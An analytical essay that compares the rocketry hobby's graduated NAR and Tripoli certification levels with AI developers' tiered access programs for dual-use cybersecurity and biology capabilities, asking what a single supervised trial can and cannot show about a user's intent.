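# Rocketry-style graduated certification as a model for tiered access to frontier AI, and what a single trial cannot show

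## What the two systems control, and what each is meant to prevent

High-power rocketry is a hobby in which adults build and launch rockets too large or too powerful to count as model rockets. In the United States, two associations, the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, certify the people who fly them. A flyer begins with the smaller high-power motors and earns the right to buy larger ones in three steps. Each step requires a certification flight, in which the flyer launches and recovers a rocket in front of witnesses.

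Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to grant access in steps as well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models to almost anyone but reserve some help with computer security (and, in OpenAI's case, biology) for users they have vetted. To vet applicants, the companies mostly review documents that prove identity, describe the applicant's work, and give assurances about account security. Neither company lists a supervised trial of the model as a requirement.

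Rocketry's procedure therefore raises the question of whether a supervised demonstration can show that someone will use a powerful AI model safely. The comparison here is an analysis based on each system's own documents, not a description of existing policy. No published proposal appears to link the two systems, though there are proposals for tiered access to AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access to the most capable systems based on legitimate need, organizational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, with identity checks, logs and a power to revoke access. Its criteria do not include a witnessed trial. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, suggests research into finer tiers that would sort requests by the likelihood of malicious use and the damage it could do.

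### Motor classes and the hazards of a large motor

A rocket motor's thrust is the force it produces, measured in newtons. Its total impulse is its average thrust multiplied by its burn time, measured in newton-seconds. A motor that averages 40 newtons for four seconds delivers 160 newton-seconds, and so does one that averages 100 newtons for 1.6 seconds.

Total impulse sets a motor's letter class, and the upper limit doubles with each letter. In NAR's *Model Rocket Motor Standards*, class A ends at 2.5 newton-seconds, B at 5, and so on up to G at 160. If the doubling continues, O ends at 40,960 newton-seconds, so the largest O motor delivers 256 times the total impulse of the largest G.

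Model rocketry covers motors up to class G, and a rocket above 160 newton-seconds counts as high-power. NAR's *High Power Rocketry* also classifies a rocket as high-power if its average thrust exceeds 80 newtons, it contains more than 125 grams of propellant, it weighs more than 1,500 grams in total, its motor is designed to throw sparks, or its airframe has ductile metal parts. The fast-burning 160 newton-second motor described above is therefore high-power, but the slow-burning one may not be, although both are class G.

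Ordinary hobby shops do not usually carry high-power motors. Certified adults order them by mail or buy them at some launch sites. According to NAR's *High Power Rocketry Certifications*, Level 1 lets a flyer buy and use motors in classes H and I, Level 2 adds J to L, and Level 3 adds M to O. Stanford Space Initiative's *L1 Certification*, a guide for new flyers, gives the Level 1 impulse limit as 640 newton-seconds. Because the limit doubles with each class, it is 5,120 for Level 2 and 40,960 for Level 3, each eight times the limit of the level below.

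The restriction exists because failed flights can be dangerous, and flights fail fairly often. NAR's safety committee reviewed more than 20,000 flight reports from 2006 to 2010, and NAR's *Safety in High Power Rocketry* (2017), a briefing on running launches, gives an average failure rate of 8.5%. Rockets with several motors were about twice as likely to fail as simple ones. About three quarters of the failures were in the recovery system, meaning the parachute and the parts that deploy it. If the parachute doesn't deploy, the rocket can fall nose first at high speed onto whatever is below.

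Most of those flights were of model rockets. NAR says high-power flights follow the same patterns, but the 8.5% failure rate is only a rough guide to them. The risk also depends on how much harm a failure does, and heavier rockets with more energy do more. The same briefing lists strikes on vehicles and buildings, several injuries from high-power rockets, burns from motors that ignited too early, and grass fires, which usually cause a club to lose its launch site.

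The National Fire Protection Association's *Code for High Power Rocketry* (2018) aims at "reasonably safe operation" to protect the user and the public, and discourages building motors at home. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules, in the eCFR's *Moored Balloons, Kites, Amateur Rockets, and Unmanned Free Balloons*, forbid any launch that creates a hazard to people, property or other aircraft. People not involved in the launch must be at least 1,500 feet away, or a quarter of the expected altitude if that is more. An adult with the final say over whether the rocket flies must also be present. Clubs usually give a role like this to a range safety officer, who decides whether a given rocket may fly that day.

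Distance, inspection and a person with the authority to refuse a launch are sensible protections against a rocket that flies somewhere its owner did not intend.

### One model, several sets of permissions

A language model takes a written request, called a prompt, and answers in text or computer code. It can also work as an agent, running programs and acting on the results over many steps. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run with a model. Developers use two kinds of safeguards. They train the model itself to refuse some requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen the traffic and block risky requests.

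Safeguards can differ from user to user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) prints the responses that users with different permissions got to identical prompts. The first prompt asked for an exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a published security flaw in React Server Components, a common piece of web software. For an ordinary user of GPT-5.5, either the system flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or the model declined and offered harmless substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. For a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a security worker, the model wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

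A second prompt was a request to run the exploit against a live website. This time the vetted user got a refusal too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group, complied.

An access tier is a permission level of this sort that determines which models a user may use and which requests the safeguards block. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but its tiers still work this way. Under the program it now calls Daybreak, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for lower-tier users and relaxes them for approved organizations in the upper tier.

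The likeness to rocketry is weaker here. A flyer who reaches Level 3 can use a bigger motor, which brings new problems of construction and recovery, but a user who moves up an access tier may get much the same model with fewer refusals. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. There may be little new to learn at the higher tier, so a test of skill would have less to measure. Moving up instead changes how far the developer relies on the user's reasons for asking.

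Those reasons matter because the requests are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the wording of a prompt often doesn't show which the user intends. A defender needs a working exploit to confirm that a repair holds, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break into machines that nobody has repaired. Biology presents the same problem. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the company's models as useful for developing treatments and diagnostics, and acknowledges that people could misuse the same capabilities to cause biological harm.

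Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents and unskilled mistakes. Developers' own rules are sometimes broader. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy also covers dual-use work that a system's owner has not authorized, so a tester who carelessly accesses the wrong server could break the rule without meaning any harm.

### Skill, setup and intention

An examiner who signs a certificate might be vouching for the holder's skill, for the soundness of the equipment and the arrangements around it, or for the holder's intention to do only what the certificate allows. The certification flight provides much more evidence about some of these than about others.

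Rocketry certification mainly tests skill. A flyer who launches a rocket and brings it back under a working parachute has shown some grasp of stability, construction and recovery. The National Association of Rocketry (NAR), which runs certification flights, describes certification as a measure of a flyer's competence to avoid "gross violations of good modeling practice". It adds that one demonstration does not guarantee consistent safe performance. That caveat applies even to skill, which a flight is well suited to show.

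Rocketry checks the setup by inspection as well as by the flight. NAR tells the people at safety check-in to confirm that the motor is on the list of certified motors and that its thrust is high enough for the rocket's weight. The fire code requires thrust of at least three times the weight, and five times is typical. They also look at how the parachute is anchored and whether the fins are straight. According to NAR's *Rocket Safety*, the association has already tested and certified commercial motors, and it retests them periodically. These checks apply to experienced flyers too, who can still bring a rocket with a weak eyebolt.

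Rocketry relies on a promise to prevent deliberate misuse. Flyers who follow NAR's *High Power Rocket Safety Code* agree not to launch at targets, but a successful certification flight gives no evidence about whether they will keep that promise.

For some years the US government tried to cover that gap itself. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) treated the usual high-power propellant as an explosive and required a background check and a federal permit for motors above a set propellant weight. Many hobbyists objected that the associations already controlled access. In ATF's *Commerce in Explosives* (2006), the Justice Department called the clubs' self-regulation "laudable" but said that such rules could not keep large motors away from people whom federal law bars from having explosives. The government was worried about people who would never join a club, and voluntary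 certification does not bind them.

In March 2009 a federal court threw out the classification of the propellant as an explosive, and ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) announced that motors containing only that propellant no longer needed a federal permit. Igniters and some black powder products stayed under the old rules. The lawsuit was about the propellant's classification and how ATF reached it, so the ruling did not affect the government's argument about certification. Passing a club's flight test does not show that someone has lawful purposes, so anyone who cares about the purposes has to check them separately.

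Rocketry seems able to manage with little checking of flyers' intentions because deliberate harm is not its usual problem. Flyers normally want the parachute to open as much as spectators do. The risk history in NAR's 2017 briefing lists electrocutions, fires, strikes and burns, but no attacks.

AI developers cannot assume so much, though they do ask about skill and setup. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a company's in-house red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) can support its application with testers' professional certificates. Applicants must also attest to security controls, such as multi-factor login and the regular replacement of access keys. Developers ask about setup partly because someone with bad intentions could steal the account of an honest but careless customer.

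But most of the vetting concerns who the user is and what the work is for. OpenAI grants wider access when it is more confident about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. Its biology program is meant to separate credible researchers from "actors without a legitimate scientific need". Anthropic bars any request with "stated malicious intent" in every tier. That rule catches only people who state their intent, which is why identity and authorization matter so much. A named member of a hospital's security team who is testing the hospital's own network has an ordinary reason to ask for an exploit and an employer who can answer for the work.

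Identity and authorization are still only indirect evidence of intent. An employee with a real job and real permission can secretly plan to misuse their access. OpenAI evidently has this in mind, since the terms of its biology program refer to insider-risk controls at the customer's organization and to a named person there who oversees use of the program.

Skill still matters for AI. A well-meaning tester with permission to attack live systems could mistype an address and break into a stranger's server, and a supervised exercise might well reveal that the tester does not check addresses. The rocketry model carries over fairly naturally to accidents like this. It does not carry over to misuse, because skill makes a flyer safer to stand near but makes an attacker with a permissive model more dangerous, and a skilled attacker would probably do better in the exercise than a clumsy one. A demonstration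 for model users would have to reveal something about intention, which a certification flight is not designed to do, or leave intention to other checks.

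## How a rocket flyer earns each level

In the early days of high-power rocketry, according to a wiki kept by MIT's rocket team, Tripoli let members qualify by flying one class G motor, the largest class in model rocketry. They could then buy any motor on the market, up to class M. A member who had flown only the largest G motor could therefore move straight to one with up to 64 times its total impulse. NAR opposed high-power rocketry at the time and kept it out of its launches.

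Both associations now require a separate flight for each level, on a motor that belongs to that level.

### Eight motor classes, three levels

Tripoli's safety code (2024) sets a minimum distance between people and the launch pad, and that distance grows with total impulse. The table lists those distances beside the motor classes that each level covers.

| Level | Motor class | Total impulse (newton-seconds) | Minimum distance, one motor |
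|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 160.01–320 | 100 feet |
| 1 | I | 320.01–640 | 100 feet |
| 2 | J | 640.01–1,280 | 100 feet |
| 2 | K | 1,280.01–2,560 | 200 feet |
| 2 | L | 2,560.01–5,120 | 300 feet |
| 3 | M | 5,120.01–10,240 | 500 feet |
| 3 | N | 10,240.01–20,480 | 1,000 feet |
| 3 | O | 20,480.01–40,960 | 1,500 feet |

Rockets with several motors need more room, from 200 feet at the bottom of the range to 2,000 feet at the top.

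A candidate may certify on any motor in the level, including the smallest. Someone who earns Level 3 with a motor just above 5,120 newton-seconds may then fly the largest O motor, which has nearly eight times the total impulse, without another certification flight. The flight is evidence of how the candidate handles the chosen motor, but the association then trusts the flyer with much larger ones.

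The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of choice. According to Tripoli's *High Power Certification Overview*, Tripoli recognizes certifications from the Canadian Association of Rocketry, which divides the same motors into four levels, with H and I in separate ones. State law can also set a lower ceiling. According to Harvey Mudd College's student guide, *Rocketry Certification*, a Level 3 flyer in California may not fly motors above class M.

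### Levels 1 and 2

A candidate for Level 1 must be at least 18 and belong to the association. Under NAR's *Level 1 HPR Certification Procedures*, a government identity document can prove age, and a membership card or payment receipt can prove membership. Neither association's procedure requires candidates to say what they want the motors for. Younger flyers have separate, supervised routes. NAR's *Junior HPR Level 1 Participation Program Procedures* cover ages 14 to 17. Tripoli takes junior members from age 12 and converts their junior certification to Level 1 if they are still members at 18.

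The candidate then builds a rocket, from a kit or from scratch, that can withstand a high-power motor. Two people cannot certify with the same rocket. Tripoli's *Level 1 Certification* lets the certifier reject a prefabricated rocket that shows too little of the candidate's own work. Tripoli also rules out odd shapes, such as flying saucers and pyramids, and requires the rocket to come down under a parachute. NAR accepts any "active" recovery system, which is usually also a parachute.

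Before the flight, NAR's certifiers inspect the rocket, work through a checklist and question the candidate aloud. They may ask what the motor's designation means. An H128, for example, is an H motor with an average thrust of 128 newtons. They may also ask about the rocket's center of gravity, where it balances, and its center of pressure, the point where the sideways forces of the air effectively act. The center of gravity has to be nearer the nose so that, if a gust tilts the rocket, the air pushes the tail back into line. If the center of pressure were nearer the nose, the same push would turn the rocket further off course. A candidate who built a well-designed kit might fly it perfectly without knowing any of this, so the questions test knowledge that a successful flight doesn't show.

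Some motors come as parts that the flyer assembles and can reload. A NAR certifier has to be present while the candidate assembles one, but Tripoli only asks its certifiers to be available for questions.

The certifiers must watch the flight in person, and NAR does not accept a video. They look for a stable climb, a working recovery system and a safe landing. The candidate then brings the rocket back so they can check that the motor stayed in place and that the rocket could fly again without repair. One kind of damage, a "zipper", is a slit that the parachute's cord tears in the body tube when the parachute opens while the rocket is moving too fast. NAR leaves zippers to the certifiers' judgment, while Tripoli accepts a slit no longer than a quarter of the rocket's diameter.

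NAR normally requires two certifiers, both adult members and neither related to the candidate. At least one must hold the level the candidate is attempting, though a flyer with a higher level can certify the candidate alone. Tripoli requires only one certifier, who must be a prefect (the head of a local club), a director of the association or a member of its Technical Advisory Panel, which also supplies its Level 3 reviewers. NAR revokes the certification of any candidate who falsifies data, and it can expel certifiers who do the same.

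Level 2 adds a written exam. NAR's *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures*, revised in December 2025, requires candidates to answer at least 35 of 40 questions correctly. The questions come from a pool of 100 in NAR's study guide, and the practice tests cover regulations, motor designations, range safety and stability. A candidate who fails may try another version immediately, but must wait at least a week after a second failure. Tripoli's *Level 2 Certification* sets a slightly higher pass mark of 45 out of 50. Browning's *Advanced Certification Study Guide* divides Tripoli's 50 questions into 25 technical questions and 25 on safety.

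A Tripoli certifier still gives the exam and destroys the paper afterwards. A club officer or another experienced member used to supervise NAR's exam too, under its *Level 2 HPR Certification Procedures* as they stood in January 2022. NAR candidates now take the exam online through their own accounts and learn whether each answer is right as soon as they click it. NAR's instructions don't mention a supervisor. Since the questions are public, the exam mostly shows that a candidate has studied the rules, and it does little to stop someone from looking up the answers.

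The Level 2 flight follows much the same procedure as Level 1, with a J, K or L motor. NAR allows several motors totaling up to 5,120 newton-seconds, but Tripoli allows only one. Neither association sets a waiting period or a minimum number of Level 1 flights. NAR expects candidates to gain experience with more H and I motors first and suggests keeping a flight log, but requires neither. Tripoli forbids its certifiers to add requirements, such as flight experience. A capable beginner could therefore reach Level 2 with two successful flights and an exam.

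At its launches, Tripoli also lets Level 2 members fly "research" motors, which have not passed certification testing. The certification flight doesn't test this privilege, because the flyer must use a certified motor. NAR does not allow research motors at its launches.

### The Level 3 review

At Level 3 the associations examine the rocket long before launch and require more experience of the flyer. Tripoli's *Level 3 Certification* requires a log of three successful flights on Level 2 motors. The Level 2 certification flight counts as one, so a candidate may need only two more. In at least two of the three, an electronic flight controller must have triggered a parachute to eject.

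NAR recently began requiring candidates to have a log of at least three Level 2 flights before starting the Level 3 process. In June 2024, NAR's *Level 3 HPR Certification* still treated a log as helpful but optional. The association expected "significant" experience, such as flights on K and L motors, and let the reviewer who mentored the project decide whether the candidate had enough.

Tripoli's emphasis on electronics reflects how large rockets come down. In a small rocket, a charge in the motor usually pushes the parachute out after a fixed delay. Above 2,560 newton-seconds, Tripoli requires an electronic system independent of the motor. A flight computer typically senses air pressure or acceleration and fires a small explosive charge near apogee, the highest point of the flight. Many rockets use dual deployment, in which the first charge separates the rocket or releases a small parachute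 and a second charge releases the main parachute lower down. The rocket falls quickly for most of the descent, so it drifts less in the wind.

A Tripoli candidate first chooses two Level 3 reviewers and sends them a design with dimensioned drawings, a list of materials, a wiring diagram for the recovery electronics and flight simulations. The reviewers can ask for changes, and a first-time candidate may not start building until both have signed. The rocket has to be new. At NAR, a member of the Level 3 Certification Committee also reviews the plans before construction and decides whether the rocket is strong enough for launch and recovery.

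The reviewers then need evidence that the candidate built the approved design. Assembly hides much of the structure, so NAR asks for photographs of the hidden parts with a ruler or coin for scale. Candidates may also invite a committee member to inspect those parts before they are covered. If nobody has inspected them and the photographs are poor, the reviewer may refuse approval. Tripoli asks for frequent updates and pictures of the candidate at work, and requires the candidate to assemble every section personally, from the motor mount to the wiring. NAR asks that the candidate "substantially" build the rocket, which includes mounting each fin and installing the electronics.

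NAR's reviewers approve the construction and the recovery system separately, and they must receive the technical data at least five days before the flight. The candidate also supplies the rocket's predicted speed off the launcher, maximum altitude and maximum acceleration, along with checklists for preparing the rocket and for making it safe after a failure. NAR asks for a center of gravity at least one body diameter ahead of the center of pressure. For a complex shape, the candidate can show stability by flying a model at least half the rocket's size. The recovery electronics must already have worked in a ground test or an earlier flight.

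Both associations require redundant recovery electronics. Tripoli requires two completely separate systems, each with its own battery, switch, flight computer and explosive charges. NAR also requires separate batteries, switches, computers and igniters, but lets the two systems share a charge. If each system failed to fire once in 20 flights, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 400 flights. The second system would help less if one fault could disable both, for instance if the candidate made the same wiring mistake twice. It also cannot free a stuck parachute, and it adds another device that might fire too early.

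One flyer in the forum thread *L3 certification gallery* describes having both of those last problems. On the first Level 3 attempt, the rocket reached 5,990 feet, but the main parachute jammed in the body and the rocket came down hard. A month later, the flyer tried again with the same rocket and type of motor. An altimeter set off a charge just as the motor burned out, and the rocket broke apart near its top speed. The flyer passed on the third attempt, after several years away from the hobby. This is only one person's account, but it shows that a rocket can pass expert review and still fail.

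On launch day the Tripoli reviewer compares the finished rocket with the approved design. If the candidate arrives without the design packet or a completed data form, the flight has to wait. Tripoli requires one reviewer to witness the launch, while NAR requires two witnesses, a member of its Level 3 committee and another flyer who holds Level 2 or 3. Both NAR witnesses must approve the rocket before it flies, and either can reject the attempt afterwards.

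### What fails a flight

At Level 3, Tripoli refuses certification if any of the following happens:

- The motor fails violently, which flyers call a "cato", or comes loose.
- The rocket is too damaged to fly again safely.
- It goes above the permitted altitude or drifts outside the permitted area.
- The recovery system fails to deploy, tangles, or otherwise lets the rocket fall faster than its design intended, even if the rocket is unharmed.
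- In a dual-deployment flight, the first event happens too far from apogee, or the main parachute comes out at apogee.
- Any part comes down without a recovery system.
- The rocket lands at more than 35 feet per second.
- The flight breaks any other rule in the safety code.

The lists for Levels 1 and 2 are much the same, but omit the entries on loose motors and dual-deployment timing. Tripoli tells its certifiers to follow the list strictly so that every candidate faces the same standard. A flight with a tangled parachute would therefore fail even if the rocket landed softly in mud.

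NAR gives its witnesses more discretion. They can pass a flight whose parachute deployed in an unexpected way if they think the rocket came down safely. But NAR is stricter about getting the rocket back. It will not certify a flight that ends in a tree or on a power line, even if everyone can see the rocket, whereas a Tripoli reviewer may inspect it where it hangs.

NAR also recommends a descent speed of 20 feet per second, well below Tripoli's limit of 35. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a 40-pound rocket would have about 340 joules at 20 feet per second and about 1,030 at 35. *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (2013), an NAR training briefing for range safety officers, gives the energy of a rocket of that weight descending under its parachute at 30 feet per second as 759 joules, about the same as the briefing's figure for a .357 Magnum. A rocket can therefore meet every requirement and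 still land hard enough that it could seriously injure someone underneath.

Most of these criteria are physical events that a witness can see or a flight computer can record, so the result is hard to dispute. But because the candidate passes or fails largely on what the rocket does, a careless builder whose rocket happens to fly well will pass unless someone notices the carelessness at inspection.

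### Reviewers who advise and then judge

Tripoli candidates choose both reviewers, so they can pick friends or people known to be lenient. The reviewers then advise on the project and decide whether it has succeeded. A reviewer who has suggested changes and followed the work for months may want the flight to count, and may struggle to see flaws in their own advice. NAR bars relatives from certifying a candidate at Levels 1 and 2, but neither association's Level 3 procedure repeats that rule.

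It is hard to tell how often any of this affects a decision, because Tripoli does not appear to publish its reviewers' pass rates. Its procedure does limit favoritism. Both reviewers have to approve the design, so one lenient reviewer is not enough, and the failure list leaves little room for leniency when a parachute has failed in front of a crowd. The ban on extra conditions also protects candidates from a hostile reviewer. But only one reviewer has to attend the flight, so the final decision may rest with a single adviser.

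NAR separates the roles a little more. The committee members who approved the construction and recovery packages don't have to witness the flight, and the second witness can come from outside the committee. The same members may still do both, and a committee member mentors the project here too.

When a heavy rocket will fly near people, it is better for reviewers to advise as well as judge, because they can prevent a dangerous mistake. A reviewer who only judged might have to let the mistake happen and record the failure. But a successful flight is then partly the reviewers' achievement. It shows that the candidate can build and fly a large rocket while experts check the work, and most later flights will not have that help. Tripoli sends a design to a special committee only if the rocket may exceed 100,000 feet or has more total impulse than class O allows.

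### What applies to every later flight

NAR warns that a single demonstration "does not guarantee consistent safe performance" and that certification does not replace competent people on the range. Several controls therefore apply again at each purchase or launch, whatever the flyer's level.

The fire code allows only certified users aged 18 or over to buy or possess high-power motors, according to NAR's *Laws & Regulations*. Many states have adopted the hobby's fire codes (Lubliner, 2024, *Launch Fever*). Tripoli publishes a weekly list of its members so that dealers can check a buyer's level. The 2026 edition of the code also has a section on keeping sales records, according to the contents listed on Standards.ie. These checks can stop a Level 1 flyer from buying an M motor, but a dealer can't tell from a current membership how recently or how well the buyer has flown.

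The flyer also needs somewhere to launch, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to authorize high-power flights there. It does this with what NAR calls a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, which covers a place and a period of time that can be a year. NAR tells clubs to apply more than 45 days ahead, with a map and details of the number of rockets, their altitude and their recovery systems. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires anyone flying a rocket above the model class to notify air traffic control, which can then warn pilots, though aircraft still have priority.

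A Level 3 flyer with a valid waiver may still have to wait for better weather. FAA rules forbid launching into clouds, and Tripoli stops launches when sustained winds exceed 20 miles per hour or a thunderstorm comes within 10 miles.

Range staff inspect every rocket at a Tripoli launch, much as they do at NAR launches. Except on certification flights, Tripoli members may fly only within their current level, and they must show proof of it when asked. NAR advises clubs to put their most experienced and safety-conscious people at check-in. Even they can miss problems, because the parachute is usually packed before the rocket arrives. NAR considers recovery failures the hardest kind to prevent, so it encourages flyers to have someone else check the packing beforehand. An inspector who has any doubt at check-in should have the rocket taken apart.

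Under Tripoli's code, not even the launch director may override the range safety officer's safety decisions. Lubliner describes the same rule for NAR launches, and adds that the officer may refuse a flight that meets every written requirement. Lubliner worries about "launch fever", the urge, after months of building and a long drive, to go ahead despite warning signs. A certificate offers little protection against this urge, and a Level 3 flyer with an expensive rocket may feel it more than a beginner does.

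NAR's *Trained Safety Officer Program* requires trainees to complete 15 high-power check-ins, including three for rockets with electronic deployment, serve as range safety officer for 10 high-power launches, and evaluate a launch site. NAR requires far less supervised repetition of flyers, who earn each level with one successful certification flight.

Some accidents begin after check-in. Lubliner describes an incident in which a person on a ladder was using a file to enlarge a hole in a rocket on the launch pad when the nose cone shot off. The file had probably touched the electronics and set off a charge. Nobody was hurt. Lubliner advises range staff to stop any work at the pad beyond what is needed to arm the rocket, launch it or make it safe.

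### Keeping a level

Neither association asks members in good standing to repeat a certification flight. A level stays valid as long as the membership does, even if the flyer has not launched anything for years.

Tripoli members who let their membership lapse can lose their certification level. Level 1 members keep their level if they renew within 60 months. Level 2 and Level 3 members keep theirs if they renew within 24 months, but must first retake the written exam if they renew between 24 and 60 months. After 60 months, everyone returns to Level 0. A former Level 3 flyer who has to start again may reuse a previously approved rocket, but must still get the design approved and make another certification flight.

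NAR is more lenient and reinstates a lapsed member's certification on request. Its procedures give no time limit. Since Tripoli accepts proof of a NAR level, someone who has belonged to both associations might be able to avoid Tripoli's exam by renewing with NAR first. Tripoli's published lapse rules don't cover that possibility.

A Level 3 Tripoli member who returns after three years must take an exam on theory and safety rules, and can then fly an O motor without a new certification flight. The exam may reveal forgotten rules, but it won't show whether the flyer can still pack a parachute properly.

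### Failure and accident figures

NAR and Tripoli do not appear to publish failure or accident rates for certified flyers, or the pass rate for certification attempts. NAR's *Safety Information* lists seven safety reports, briefings and guides, the oldest from 1997, and none of the titles suggests a study of these rates. The available figures mix flyers of different levels with uncertified people.

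NAR's overall failure rate of 8.5% has this problem. Its 2013 briefing traces the figure to a 2005 review of 6,169 flights, of which 523 failed. The safety committee checked the result against two other sets, of 4,546 and 9,622 flights. The three sets total 20,337 flights, presumably the "over 20,000" in the 2017 briefing, although that briefing dates them to 2006 to 2010. Of the 523 failures, 28% involved parts separating, 23% were "lawn darts" (rockets that dived nose first into the ground), 19% were unstable flights, and in 16% no parachute appeared.

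NOVAAR, a local NAR club, collected data on all 5,092 flights at its range from 2007 to 2009. According to NAR, it recorded 374 of them, or 7%, as unsafe. Recovery problems accounted for 230 of those and violent motor failures for 54. The rockets most likely to have safety problems were those with several stages and those with D to G motors, most of which need no certification. The briefing links the D to G problems to a student rocketry contest, so inexperience could explain much of the difference between these flights and those that require certification. The figures do not separate the effect of inexperience from that of certification.

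There is even less information about injuries. NAR's 2017 briefing lists some injuries but doesn't give the flyers' certification levels or the number of high-power flights. It also mentions a recent death from a model rocket and counts five deaths in 15 years among people trying to retrieve rockets from power lines. None of those five occurred at a NAR or Tripoli launch. NAR puts the number of model rocket launches since 1957 at more than 500 million, but without a similar total for high-power rockets, nobody can calculate their injury rate.

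The 2013 briefing describes one failed Level 3 attempt. The parachute did not deploy, and the rocket fell toward the area where the launch crew works, missing the crowd. NAR calls the event potentially lethal and puts the rocket's energy at more than 15,000 joules, about twice that of another rocket that went through the body of an SUV.

NAR's research on range safety led to changes in the fire code. ANSI's *NFPA 1127* (2008) lists improvements to the rules on recovery, launch guidance, launch sites and the distance to spectators. Those rules apply to experienced flyers as well as candidates, and none of the listed changes concerns the certification flight.

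## How AI developers grant access in tiers

The AI tiers are much newer than the rocketry levels. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale (Fortune, 2026). Individuals could join by submitting a photo of a government ID (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also announced an invitation-only program that teams could ask to join if they wanted more permissive models. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers, with a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful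 cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI's program had become Daybreak, with two tiers. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced Glasswing and an older single-level program with three tiers.

Both companies had reasons to move quickly. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have equally strong models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A flyer loses little by waiting for a larger motor, but a security team that has to wait for a stronger model may leave other people's systems open to attack.

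### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, currently Claude Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Joining the program at any tier gives access to the Mythos models, and moving up a tier changes which security requests the safeguards allow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company offers that model only through its verification programs because the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology are dual-use.

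Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Security teams can apply, as can individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and accept the program's terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days and sets no default limit on users per organization.

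Organizations must also attest that they use multi-factor login and that they replace their API keys, the passwords that let software call a model, at least every seven days. On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will start requiring phishing-resistant login, which a fake sign-in page cannot capture. It will also stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier.

Red Team Access adds offensive work, letting users develop exploits, build attack tools and run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Only organizations can apply, with up to 75 users each. They must attest to phishing-resistant login, background checks, devices under the organization's control and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the reviews.

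The evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

- An in-house red team shows that its employer has an established security program, for example with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for information security) or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It names its lead, estimates its size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, public evidence of its work or a redacted report of an internal test.
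- A penetration testing firm can use a single item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability.
- A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work, such as a client reference.

These requirements make it hard for a stranger to fake a security company quickly, but meeting them is weaker evidence about the people who will use the model. Credit for finding a vulnerability, for instance, may reflect one employee's work at a firm that wants access for dozens.

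Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, and for research into the most severe techniques. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government and sets no target time for the review. Access is limited to 25 users, and the security requirements add single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Claims Journal reports that existing Glasswing members will move into this tier, so some organizations will enter based on earlier vetting.

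In every tier, even Specialized Access, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program does not change the biology safeguards.

Anthropic measured the effect of the tiers on Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the benchmark's scenarios as capturing the uncertainty of a real attack and how its steps depend on one another. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for users outside the program. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access,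 the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

On these tasks, the large increase in access comes between Defense and Red Team, and an organization can qualify for Red Team Access with documents and attestations. The results cannot show what Specialized Access adds, because none of the 50 tasks was still blocked under Red Team Access.

By default, approval covers only an organization's own security work. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. The firm's staff must review the results before delivering them, and the clients may not prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model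 directly, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk.

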